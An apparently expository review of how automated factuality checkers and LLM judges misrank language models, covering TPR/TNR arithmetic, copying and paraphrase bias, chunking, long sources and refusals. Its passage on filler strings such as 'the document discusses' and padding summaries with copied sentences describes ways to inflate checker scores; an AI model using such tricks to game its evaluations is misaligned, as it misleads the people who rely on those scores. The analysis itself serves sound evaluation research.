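If a checker's TPR and TNR are the same for every system, the error rate it reports is a linear function of the true one, with slope TPR + TNR − 1. The slope is positive for any checker that does better than guessing, so with enough claims the checker ranks the systems correctly even if its rates are biased. But the reported gaps between systems are smaller than the true gaps by the same factor. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the factor is 0.6, so true error rates of 10% and 12% are reported as 16.0% and 17.2%. On the interview summaries, the factor is only 0.37 for GPT-4-turbo.

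A checker can therefore invert the ranking of two systems only by chance or if its TPR or TNR differs between them. For example, checkers tend to reject correct paraphrases more often than correct copies, so a checker might have a TPR of 95% on a system that mostly copies from the source and 85% on one that paraphrases, with a TNR of 70% on both.

| | True error rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
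|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying system** | 10% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| **Paraphrasing system** | 8% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 19.4% |

The paraphrasing system is the better of the two, but the checker makes it look much worse. Checking more claims would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A difference in TPR far smaller than ten points can reverse the ranking. If the TPR were 93.5% for the paraphrasing system, the checker would put the two systems in the wrong order. Differences in TNR matter less when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 10%, lowering the TPR by ten points raises the reported error rate by nine points, while lowering the TNR by ten points reduces it by one.

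Differences of this size do occur. These are the error rates, in percent, for the part of RAGTruth called MARCO, where models answer search queries from retrieved passages:

| System | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.0 | 22.8 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
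| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 33.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B are three points apart by human labels but 22 points apart by Bespoke's. A checker with the same TPR and TNR for both systems could not widen the gap, because it would multiply the true gap by TPR + TNR − 1, which is never above 1.

The table implies that Bespoke's TPR is at least about 19 points higher on GPT-4's claims than on Llama-2-70B's. Bespoke flags 4.3% of GPT-4's claims, so it rejects at most about 4.3% of the supported ones, and its TPR is at least about 95.7%. It flags 26.2% of Llama-2-70B's claims, and at most 3.6 points of that can be correct flags. At least 22.6 points are therefore false alarms, so its TPR is at most 77%.

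RAGTruth's annotators missed some hallucinations, which could explain part of this. But multiplying Llama-2-70B's error rate by 1.68, the factor Yu and colleagues found, would only bring it to about 6% and would leave most of the 19-point difference in TPR.

### How often the rankings are wrong

Godbole and Jia applied their z-test to pairs of systems on eight datasets, using human labels and then a checker's labels. On average, only one of the two sets of labels showed a significant difference for 26% of pairs when the checker was GPT-4-turbo and 20% when it was Bespoke. Bespoke's average is closer to 22% in the tables in their appendix.

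Those tables cover 93 pairs of systems. The human labels show no significant difference in 46 of them, but GPT-4-turbo found one in 14 of those 46. The human labels show a significant difference in the other 47, and GPT-4-turbo missed 10 of these. Bespoke found 8 false differences and missed 12 real ones. GPT-4-turbo's five mistakes on the interview summaries all involve Model-Extra, because the gaps among the lettered models are too small to be significant.

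Checkers often misjudge a pair only narrowly. A pair counts as an error if z is 2.0 by human labels and 1.9 by the checker's, though the two results are practically the same. Some of the differences in the human labels are also doubtful. On the council-meeting summaries, people found five significant differences, four of which, judging by the error rates, are between model D and other letters. If the letters are mixtures of the same models, those four are probably due to sampling chance, and Bespoke was right not to reproduce them.

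A checker that ranks the wrong system significantly ahead would do more harm. Godbole and Jia's tables contain one such case, although they write that this never happened. On MARCO, human labels show that Llama-2-70B makes significantly fewer errors than Mistral-7B (3.6% against 8.4%). MiniCheck-RoBERTa estimated 32.3% for Llama-2-70B and 26.2% for Mistral-7B, a significant difference in the opposite direction. Bespoke also ranked the two in the wrong order, but the difference was not significant.

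On three of the four parts of RAGTruth, the tables cover only 6 of the 15 possible pairs of the six systems. The counts of ties and differences fit the four Llama and Mistral models, so the comparison seems to leave out OpenAI's two, which are easy to tell from the rest. Leaving them out would make the test harder. The checkers do well where systems differ widely. On LFQA, the systems' error rates as judged by humans run from 7.4% to 78.9%, and Bespoke misjudged none of the 15 pairs.

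### Two kinds of correlation

Godbole and Jia also measured how well each checker's ranking matches the human one on the six datasets where the true rates are not too close together. The table gives their average values for two correlations, along with balanced accuracy over all 14 datasets.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.9% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
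| Bespoke | 76.7% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 73.3% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 72.8% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.2% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the reported rates follow a straight-line function of the true ones. It makes checkers look better than tau does because a few widely separated systems can dominate it. On MARCO, Bespoke has a Pearson correlation of 0.83 but a tau of only 0.47. Bespoke puts OpenAI's two models well ahead of the other four, as people do, and that large gap is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation. Among the other four, it inverts four of the six pairs, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B.

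Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how well a checker estimates error rates or ranks systems. GPT-3.5-turbo has the lowest balanced accuracy in the table but the second-best tau. On MARCO, its balanced accuracy is 70.2%, compared with 78.0% for Bespoke, but its tau is 0.87. On ExpertQA, MiniCheck-RoBERTa has a balanced accuracy of 56.7%, barely better than guessing, and overstates one system's error rate by 64 points, yet it has only one inversion, fewer than any of the other four.

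These comparisons are weak evidence, however. The gap between 0.84 and 0.67 is little more than one extra pair of systems in the wrong order per dataset. A random ordering of six systems would reach a tau of 0.47 or more about 14% of the time. Godbole and Jia call correlation analysis unreliable with so few systems, and note that similar studies in machine translation compare 10 to 16. In the published version of their paper, they add that current benchmarks may not be good enough to show whether checkers can rank systems.

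The choice of systems matters as well as their number. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of LLM judges differ too much from how developers use the judges, so they test them on systems closer in capability. Developers normally compare a new model with the previous one, and a checker that can separate GPT-4 from Llama-2-7B may still be of little help in making that comparison.

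### How many claims a ranking needs

Suppose that two systems have true error rates of 10% and 12%, and that a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test. The number of claims it needs from each system is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. With perfect human labels, this comes to about 3,800 claims per system.

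With a checker that has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% for both systems, the team has to tell apart rates of 16.0% and 17.2%, which takes about 15,000 claims per system. The smaller gap multiplies the number of claims needed by 2.8, and the greater random variation at higher rates multiplies it by another 1.4. The extra claims add little expense because no person has to read them, so in this case a mediocre checker with a lot of data can replace human labels.

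The datasets that Godbole and Jia used are far smaller than this. TofuEval's development data contain roughly 280 interview sentences for each letter. At error rates around 20%, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of nine or ten points, but not one of two or three. Many of the ties in the human labels may therefore be real differences that the samples were too small to show.

The test also assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same response tend to be wrong together. For example, a model that misreads a passage may write three bad sentences about it. If each response has five claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many human-labelled claims, or about 6,900 per system instead of 3,800. Running both systems on the same inputs can offset some of this increase, because comparing them input by input removes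 the variation in how hard the sources are. Godbole and Jia recommend that future benchmarks label more outputs on the same inputs, from more systems.

No sample is large enough if the checker's TPR differs between the systems. In the example of copying and paraphrasing, a few hundred claims would make the wrong order statistically significant. Research on search engines gives some idea of how often this could happen. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) compared 35 to 100 search systems on each of five test collections, using language models to judge which results were relevant. Significance tests based on those judgements found very many differences between systems that human judgements didn't support.

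The same arithmetic applies to judging relevance and checking claims, although the tasks differ. Godbole and Jia therefore ask researchers who report that one system hallucinates less than another to validate the checker on claims from both systems.

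## How copying, paraphrase, filler and document length change a checker's score

A checker's TPR and TNR can differ between two systems because the systems write differently. One may copy sentences from the source while another rewords them, or one may state single facts while another combines facts from distant pages. Several research groups have tested whether these differences change a checker's verdicts, and some of the effects are large.

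### Copied errors and rejected paraphrases

Godbole and Jia measured copying with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the source. For example, a new claim about the Eiffel Tower news item, "The operator will refund tickets bought on Monday", has seven word pairs. Six of them are in the source, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 86%, but the claim is unsupported because the refund is for tickets bought online. Another new claim, "Striking workers forced the landmark to shut", is supported, but none of its six pairs is in the source, so its ROUGE-2 precision is zero.

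Godbole and Jia divided the benchmark into five kinds of task, sorted the claims for each into five bins by overlap, and computed each checker's TPR and TNR in every bin. Where overlap was high, the checkers missed many unsupported claims, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers to questions. Where overlap was low, all five checkers rejected more of the supported claims. This favours a system that copies, because the checker passes more of its correct sentences and misses more of its errors.

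However, this correlation doesn't prove that the checkers respond to matching words. A sentence that copies nearly all its words and is still wrong usually contains one small error, such as a swapped name, and small errors are hard for anyone to catch.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how well surface features predict the human labels. They trained a small neural network on six features, including word-pair overlap, the share of names that also occur in the source, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. They applied it to newer data, including most of LLM-AggreFact. They called an example "easy" if the network predicted its label correctly and confidently, "hard" if it was confidently wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

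They ran six checkers on the three groups:

- QuestEval, a question-answering metric
- SummaC-Conv, an entailment checker
- UniEval, AlignScore and a 2024 MiniCheck model, all trained for the task
- GPT-4o-mini, prompted as an LLM judge

All six checkers did best on the easy examples and clearly worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined most, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less.

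Wrong human labels could cause part of the drop. If an annotator marks a correctly copied sentence as unsupported, the network confidently predicts "supported" and the example counts as hard. A checker that correctly calls the sentence supported is then scored as wrong. Seo and colleagues' review showed that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and such errors are probably more common in the hard group.

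### Harmless edits and empty sentences

Editing a summary without changing its facts is a more direct test. Ramprasad and Wallace paired summaries that contained an error with versions that a person had corrected using as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in eight ways meant to preserve the facts, such as using synonyms, shuffling the sentences or simplifying them. A good checker should raise its score for the correction and hardly change it for the rewrites.

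QuestEval's scores didn't meaningfully rise for the corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to the rewrites, and some checkers' scores changed more for a rewrite than for a correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation. In one case, an author who was mistaken about the day of a test became, in the rewrite, an author who did not realize that the test was not on the expected day. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the ideal, although negation also affected its scores slightly.

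One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source. For every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Some of the increase may occur only because the summary has more sentences. If one of a summary's three sentences is unsupported, adding a copied sentence lowers the unsupported share from a third to a quarter. Human labels would show the same drop, so systems can lower any per-sentence error rate by padding their summaries with supported sentences. The strict rule for whole summaries removes this advantage.

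Ramprasad and Wallace then tried adding text with no content. They looked for word pairs typical of the highest-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses". From these they made a fragment, "the document discusses", and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Without any summary attached, these strings scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck.

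Adding the strings to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points. A human correction raised it by about as much, and the increase was often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by small models such as Llama-7B. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed.

A higher score doesn't always change whether a claim passes. In two cases that Ramprasad and Wallace chose as striking examples, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, and MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5, the first claim now passes but the second still fails. Both increases would therefore count in a ranking by average score, but only the first would count in a ranking by the share of claims that fail.

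Filler could affect a comparison even if nobody is trying to cheat. A model that routinely starts its summaries with "The document discusses" might get a higher score for its style. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test whether real systems benefit this way.

### What a judge already knows

GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six checkers, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and with articles altered to match them. For example, if an altered article gives 1902 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, a summary that gives 1902 is supported, and one that gives the true year, 1889, is not.

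GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with unaltered articles and in 3.1% with altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true. The average gap between its scores for the two kinds of summary also narrowed. Errors were rare even though the test was designed to produce them, so the effect is probably small on ordinary sources. It matters more when the source is fiction, a disputed account or newer than the judge's training data. In those cases it favours a system that relies on its training data over one that follows the source.

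*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges that grade answers against a reference answer. The researchers replaced the reference with a different answer and measured how accurately the judges graded against the new one. Accuracy fell when the new reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training, but hardly changed when the two agreed. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, so they probably relied on what they had learned over the reference when the two conflicted.

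The prompt can also create the opposite bias, against answers that add true details. Valjakka and colleagues used a prompt that told the judge to check whether answers were supported. When they removed the extra details from the answers, the share of true answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A judge with such a prompt scores systems that give short answers above those that add correct background.

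### Cutting the source into pieces

To see what splitting a source into chunks does, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke twice, once with the full source and once in chunks of 500 tokens. Because the model was the same both times, any difference comes from the chunking. These are the results on five of the 12 datasets that had long enough sources, in percent:

| Dataset | TPR: full / chunks | TNR: full / chunks | Balanced accuracy: full / chunks |
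|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4 / 63.3 | 86.5 / 90.6 | 85.5 / 76.9 |
| RAGTruth, Yelp part | 80.9 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 85.9 | 81.8 / 78.7 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 / 83.0 | 24.4 / 37.8 | 58.4 / 60.4 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 91.6 / 83.8 | 52.5 / 60.2 | 72.1 / 72.0 |
| RAGTruth, MARCO part | 86.0 / 84.8 | 85.7 / 85.7 | 85.9 / 85.3 |

Averaged over all 12 datasets, chunking lowered the true positive rate by 7 points and raised the true negative rate by 5. Fewer claims passed, even though keeping the best score from any chunk gives each claim several chances to pass. Balanced accuracy hardly changed on most datasets, so a benchmark average would hide the effect. The big exception is WiCE, where claims often need evidence from several places.

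Godbole and Jia also propose a score that finds the claims most at risk:

overlap loss = ROUGE-2 precision against the full source − the highest ROUGE-2 precision against any one chunk

If nine of a claim's ten word pairs appear in the full source but at most six appear in any single chunk, the loss is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. When the loss was above zero, chunking changed more than 10% of Bespoke's verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. It always changed fewer than 5% from unsupported to supported. When the loss was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets. Computing the loss requires no human labels, so a team can use it to decide which claims to check by hand.

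Chunking should therefore favour systems whose sentences each rest on one passage, and penalize systems that draw facts together. Its effect does vary from system to system. These are the error rates, in percent, on RAGTruth's summaries of CNN articles:

| System | Human labels | Bespoke, full source | Bespoke, chunks | Increase from chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
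| GPT-4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.8 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.6 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5 | 17.9 | 27.5 | 9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 4.9 |

Chunking raises Llama-2-13B's error rate about twice as much as Mistral-7B's, which reverses their order. People found fewer errors in Llama-2-13B's summaries, and Bespoke also found slightly fewer when it had the full source. When it had chunks, Llama-2-13B's error rate was almost five points higher than Mistral-7B's. The table doesn't show why chunking affects the Llama models more, but they may combine more of the article in each sentence.

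### Longer documents

The sources in these tests are mostly short. The longest one in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens (*Fast and Faithful*, 2026), which makes at most six such chunks. Checkers for contracts or scientific papers have to handle much longer sources.

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) tested 11 checkers on summaries of longer documents, including government reports, medical papers and stories. In one collection, whose sources average about 1,000 to 6,300 words, annotators found 392 of 5,299 summary sentences (7.4%) unsupported. AlignScore flagged 17% of the sentences. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to give reasons and name the type of error, flagged 21%.

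FineSurE's results imply that it caught about 285 of the 392 errors and wrongly flagged about 844 supported sentences. Three quarters of its flags were false, which is normal when errors are rare. Its TPR was about 83%, no worse than that of many checkers on short sources, so these figures don't show that length caused the false alarms.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, varied how much of the source a checker received. For each summary sentence, their program found the most similar sentences in the source and added a number of neighbouring sentences on each side. The checker scored the summary sentence against each of these passages, and the program kept the highest score and averaged over the summary. The table gives the average scores with no neighbours and with two on each side:

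| Checker | Science fiction stories | Court judgments | Computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.74 |

On the court judgments, AlignScore's average for the same summaries rises from 0.36 to 0.64, so two teams that use the same checker with different settings could report very different results. Experts wrote the story summaries, so most of the sentences are presumably supported, yet Bespoke gives them an average of 0.19 even with the extra context. A sentence that sums up a plot may have no single passage that supports it.

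Mujahid and colleagues also sorted summary sentences by their average similarity to all the sentences in the source. On the stories and judgments, broad sentences, which resemble many parts of the source, scored lower than specific ones. On the papers, broad sentences often scored higher, perhaps because several papers make the same point. So when summarizing a single long document, a system that lists details may score higher than one that explains the whole. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell whether the broad sentences were harder to check or more often wrong.

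They also repeated the test of harmless edits. Bespoke's scores changed little except when the rewrite used negation, a weakness Ramprasad and Wallace had also found in a smaller MiniCheck model. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened summaries of court judgments.

LLM judges can often read a whole document without chunking, but its length still affects their results. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) placed the evidence for a claim at different points in texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. The drop varied by model, and Qwen3-32B was the most stable. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges were also sensitive to the order of the documents in the source.

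### When a bias changes the ranking

Each of these biases can produce a wrong ranking only if the systems differ in the trait that raises or lowers the checker's score.

Two systems with very different error rates can get the same score if one copies more than the other. Suppose a checker has a TPR of 95% on copied claims and 80% on reworded ones. If one system copies 80% of its claims, its overall TPR is 92% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80). If another copies 40%, its TPR is 86%. With a TNR of 70% for both and a true error rate of 10% for the first system, the checker reports an error rate of 14.2% for that system. The second system would need a true error rate of about 0.4% to get the same result.

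If the two systems' copying rates differed by only ten points, their TPRs would still differ by 1.5 points, enough to reverse the order in the earlier example of copying and paraphrasing.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied how copying affects rankings of 16 summarization systems, all older than today's chatbots. They measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary takes from the source. They counted how often density and two entailment checkers of the time, FactCC and DAE, each put a pair of systems in the same order as human ratings did. They made this count for all pairs, then again for pairs of systems that copied relatively little and had high human ratings.

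| Measure | All pairs in the right order | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs of systems, measuring how much each system copied worked as well as using the trained checkers. Systems that copied more were usually more faithful, so a bias towards copying helped. Among the faithful systems that copied little, both checkers did worse than a coin toss. Durmus and colleagues explain that these systems have similar densities (a measure of copying), so a checker that relies on copying can barely distinguish them. That would explain results near 50%, but both checkers scored below 41%. Either the less faithful systems copied slightly more, or chance played a part, since this group has far fewer pairs.

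So a checker that mostly measures a biased feature can fail even when the systems don't differ in that feature. The fourth row of the table suggests that training can reduce the problem. Durmus and colleagues trained the checker in that row to judge support while making it hard for a second model to predict density from the checker's internal representation. It still got only 59.2% of the difficult pairs right.

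Newer checkers also do worse on summaries by stronger systems. Zhong and Litman measured the Pearson correlation between checkers' scores and human scores for individual summaries. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 on summaries by older models such as BART, 0.43 on those by open-weight language models, and 0.02 on those by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. The best checker on the last group, Gemini, reached only 0.14. Part of the decline could be due to a lack of variation in the human scores. If nearly all the summaries in a group are good, even a fairly accurate checker will have a low correlation. Correlations across individual summaries also don't show whether a checker would rank the three models in the last group correctly on average.

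In Godbole and Jia's data, chunking lowered Bespoke's average Kendall's tau over six datasets from 0.67 to 0.62, or less than half an extra inversion per dataset. On ExpertQA, tau rose. The seven-point loss in TPR therefore had little overall effect on the rankings, although it reversed the order of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the CNN summaries.

A team can compute ROUGE-2 precision and overlap loss from the sources and outputs alone, so it can check whether systems differ in how much they copy before ranking them. If two systems' averages on these measures clearly differ, the most useful claims to label by hand are reworded ones that the checker rejected and heavily copied ones that it passed.

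## Comparing 37 language models with different hallucination scores

The checkers compared so far are all meant to measure support. Comparisons of language models also use looser scores for hallucination, such as word overlap with a reference answer, and the choice of score can change which model looks best. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a wide range of scores to 37 models from the OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma families. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and have between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated responses with five decoding methods, which are ways of choosing the next word.

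### Which responses have human labels

| Dataset | Task | Who wrote the responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue based on a source | GPT-2 and three other older systems | Human |
| HaluEval | Questions and dialogue | ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones | By construction |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | The 37 models | None |
| FaithDial | Dialogue based on a source | The 37 models | None |

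Nobody labelled the responses of the 37 models, so the study can show whether different scores lead to the same conclusions about these models, but not which conclusions are right.

The main scores were:

- Rouge-L, SacreBLEU and BertScore, which measure how closely a response resembles a reference response
- K-BertScore, which measures how closely it resembles the source
- Consistency and Groundedness, two trained scorers from UniEval
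- Q², a question-answering metric
- Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue
- "GPT-4", an LLM judge that was actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini

Kulkarni and colleagues also combined five of these scores into an ensemble.

### Agreement with the labels

The table gives each metric's weighted F1 on the labelled datasets. The F1 for "hallucinated" is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of responses labelled hallucinated by the metric that really are, and R is the share of hallucinated responses that the metric labels correctly. The F1 for "supported" is calculated the same way, and weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to how common each label is. CMU, TC and WoW are the three parts of BEGIN.

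| Metric | CMU | TC | WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BertScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

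GPT-4 has the best average and is the only metric that never falls below 0.66. Critic drops from 0.83 on WoW to 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, although both are dialogue tasks. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) warns against comparing scores across benchmarks because benchmarks define and measure hallucination differently.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main results table gives weighted F1 for GPT-4 and Critic but PR-AUC for the others. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so the two metrics aren't comparable. For example, Q² has a weighted F1 ten points lower than Critic's, but the main table lists Q² at an average of 0.68 (PR-AUC) and Critic at 0.67 (weighted F1).

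### The mirage

On CMU and TC, Consistency and K-BertScore both give the correct label to the same responses more than 80% of the time. This overlap, which Kulkarni and colleagues call a mirage, results from both checkers flagging almost every response in datasets where about 82% of responses are hallucinated.

Weighted F1 hides the problem. If a metric flags everything in TC, P is 0.82 and R is 1 for "hallucinated", which gives an F1 of 0.90. The F1 for "supported" is zero. The weighted average is 0.82 × 0.90, or 0.74, the score that three individual metrics and the ensemble get on TC. GPT-4 gets less:

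| Metric | Responses flagged, of 3,805 in TC | Weighted F1 | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3,804 | 0.74 | 50% |
| K-BertScore | 3,804 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Critic | 3,704 | 0.74 | about 50% |
| GPT-4 | 1,993 | 0.71 | about 76% |

The last column can be calculated from the published accuracies and flag counts. Kulkarni and colleagues describe Critic as excelling on BEGIN, but it does no better than guessing on TC and barely better on CMU. GPT-4 is the only metric in the table that separates good responses from bad ones, yet it has the lowest weighted F1.

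The choice of thresholds may partly explain why Consistency and K-BertScore separated the responses poorly. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each continuous score the threshold that maximized its weighted F1, and when four in five responses are hallucinated, that threshold may flag nearly everything. Thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy might have worked better for these two scores. PR-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it must be compared with the right baseline. A random score's PR-AUC equals the share of responses that have the label being detected. For hallucinations in TC, that share is 0.82, not the 0.50 that Kulkarni and colleagues give.

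### Weak correlations between scores

Kulkarni and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the scores. These correlations don't depend on thresholds either, and most were weak. K-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on every dataset. But on BEGIN, Consistency had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4, so responses that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

The correlations on BEGIN and HaluEval compare scores for individual responses. Rankings of models could agree better, because averaging over many responses removes much of the noise. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 39 models on German public-sector tasks. In summarization, two scores that compare a summary with a reference had a rank correlation of 0.83. In question answering, the correlation between factual correctness (agreement with a reference answer) and faithfulness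 (agreement with the source) was only 0.62. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first on correctness and 17th on faithfulness.

Part of that gap may come from GPT-4o mini, the judge that scored faithfulness. Dalerci and colleagues found that it marked down even correct paraphrases and logical inferences. But the two scores also measure different things. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower will reopen, according to the invented news item, and the reference answer is "On Wednesday". The answer "On Wednesday, after a strike" is fully supported by the item but resembles the reference less than "On Wednesday" alone.

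Even scores with the same name can measure different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that counts only contradictions of the source. Systems with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a model with no passages scored 0.978 because it had no source to contradict.

### Do larger models hallucinate less?

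Kulkarni and colleagues found that scores did not steadily improve with model size across the metrics, and K-BertScore sometimes got worse as models got larger. They conclude that only the scores assigned by GPT-4 consistently improve with size.

In their significance tests, however, GPT-4 is one of five scores that differ significantly between size groups on both TruthfulQA and FaithDial. The others are Rouge-L, SacreBLEU, Groundedness and Q². The remaining four scores tested differ significantly on only one of the two datasets. The tests also check only whether the groups differ, so a score that gets worse with size can pass.

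The effect of model size is also hard to separate from other differences. Only the OPT and Llama families include models above 20 billion parameters, so comparing size groups also means comparing families. Within a family, newer versions also differ in their training data.

The GPT-4 judge also partly measures how closely a response resembles an expert's. On FaithDial, it compares each response with one written by an expert and counts it as hallucinated if it adds anything. A supported detail that the expert left out could therefore count against a model. If larger models write more like the experts, their scores will improve whether or not they make fewer unsupported claims. Determining whether better scores reflect fewer unsupported claims or closer resemblance would require human labels on the 37 models' responses.

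Dalerci and colleagues found a similar trend in 2026. Average faithfulness was 0.81 for models above 70 billion parameters and 0.61 for those up to 20 billion, though the small models ranged from 0.20 to 0.81. Both studies used GPT-4o mini as the judge, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Models that decline to answer

Gemma models scored well with Critic and GPT-4 but poorly on K-BertScore. Kulkarni and colleagues read the responses and found that these models often declined to answer. A refusal makes no unsupported claim, which helps the first two scores, but it resembles neither a reference nor a source, which lowers K-BertScore.

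Any hallucination rate that counts refusals as harmless favors models that decline more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge without giving them a source, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%. Among the questions they did answer, the rates were 43.6% and 60.2%. Llama's rate is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 28.7 points to 16.6.

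Leaving refusals out of the score can also mislead. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tests KnowRL, a training method meant to reduce false answers, on 500 factual questions. With KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

A fair comparison needs each model's shares of correct, wrong and declined answers. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a hallucination score doesn't measure that.

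### Human summaries against those of 2026 models

Some comparisons give the same result on every metric. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The 11,499 sources included Chinese novels, research papers, news and EU laws. Four metrics (FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore) split each summary into claims and checked them. Human summaries scored higher on all four, with average margins of 0.04 to 0.13.

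The four metrics are less independent than they seem. Liu and colleagues ran them all with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model and let each use both the source and web pages as evidence. An error that GPT-5.4 tends to make, or a gap in the evidence, could affect all four scores in the same way.

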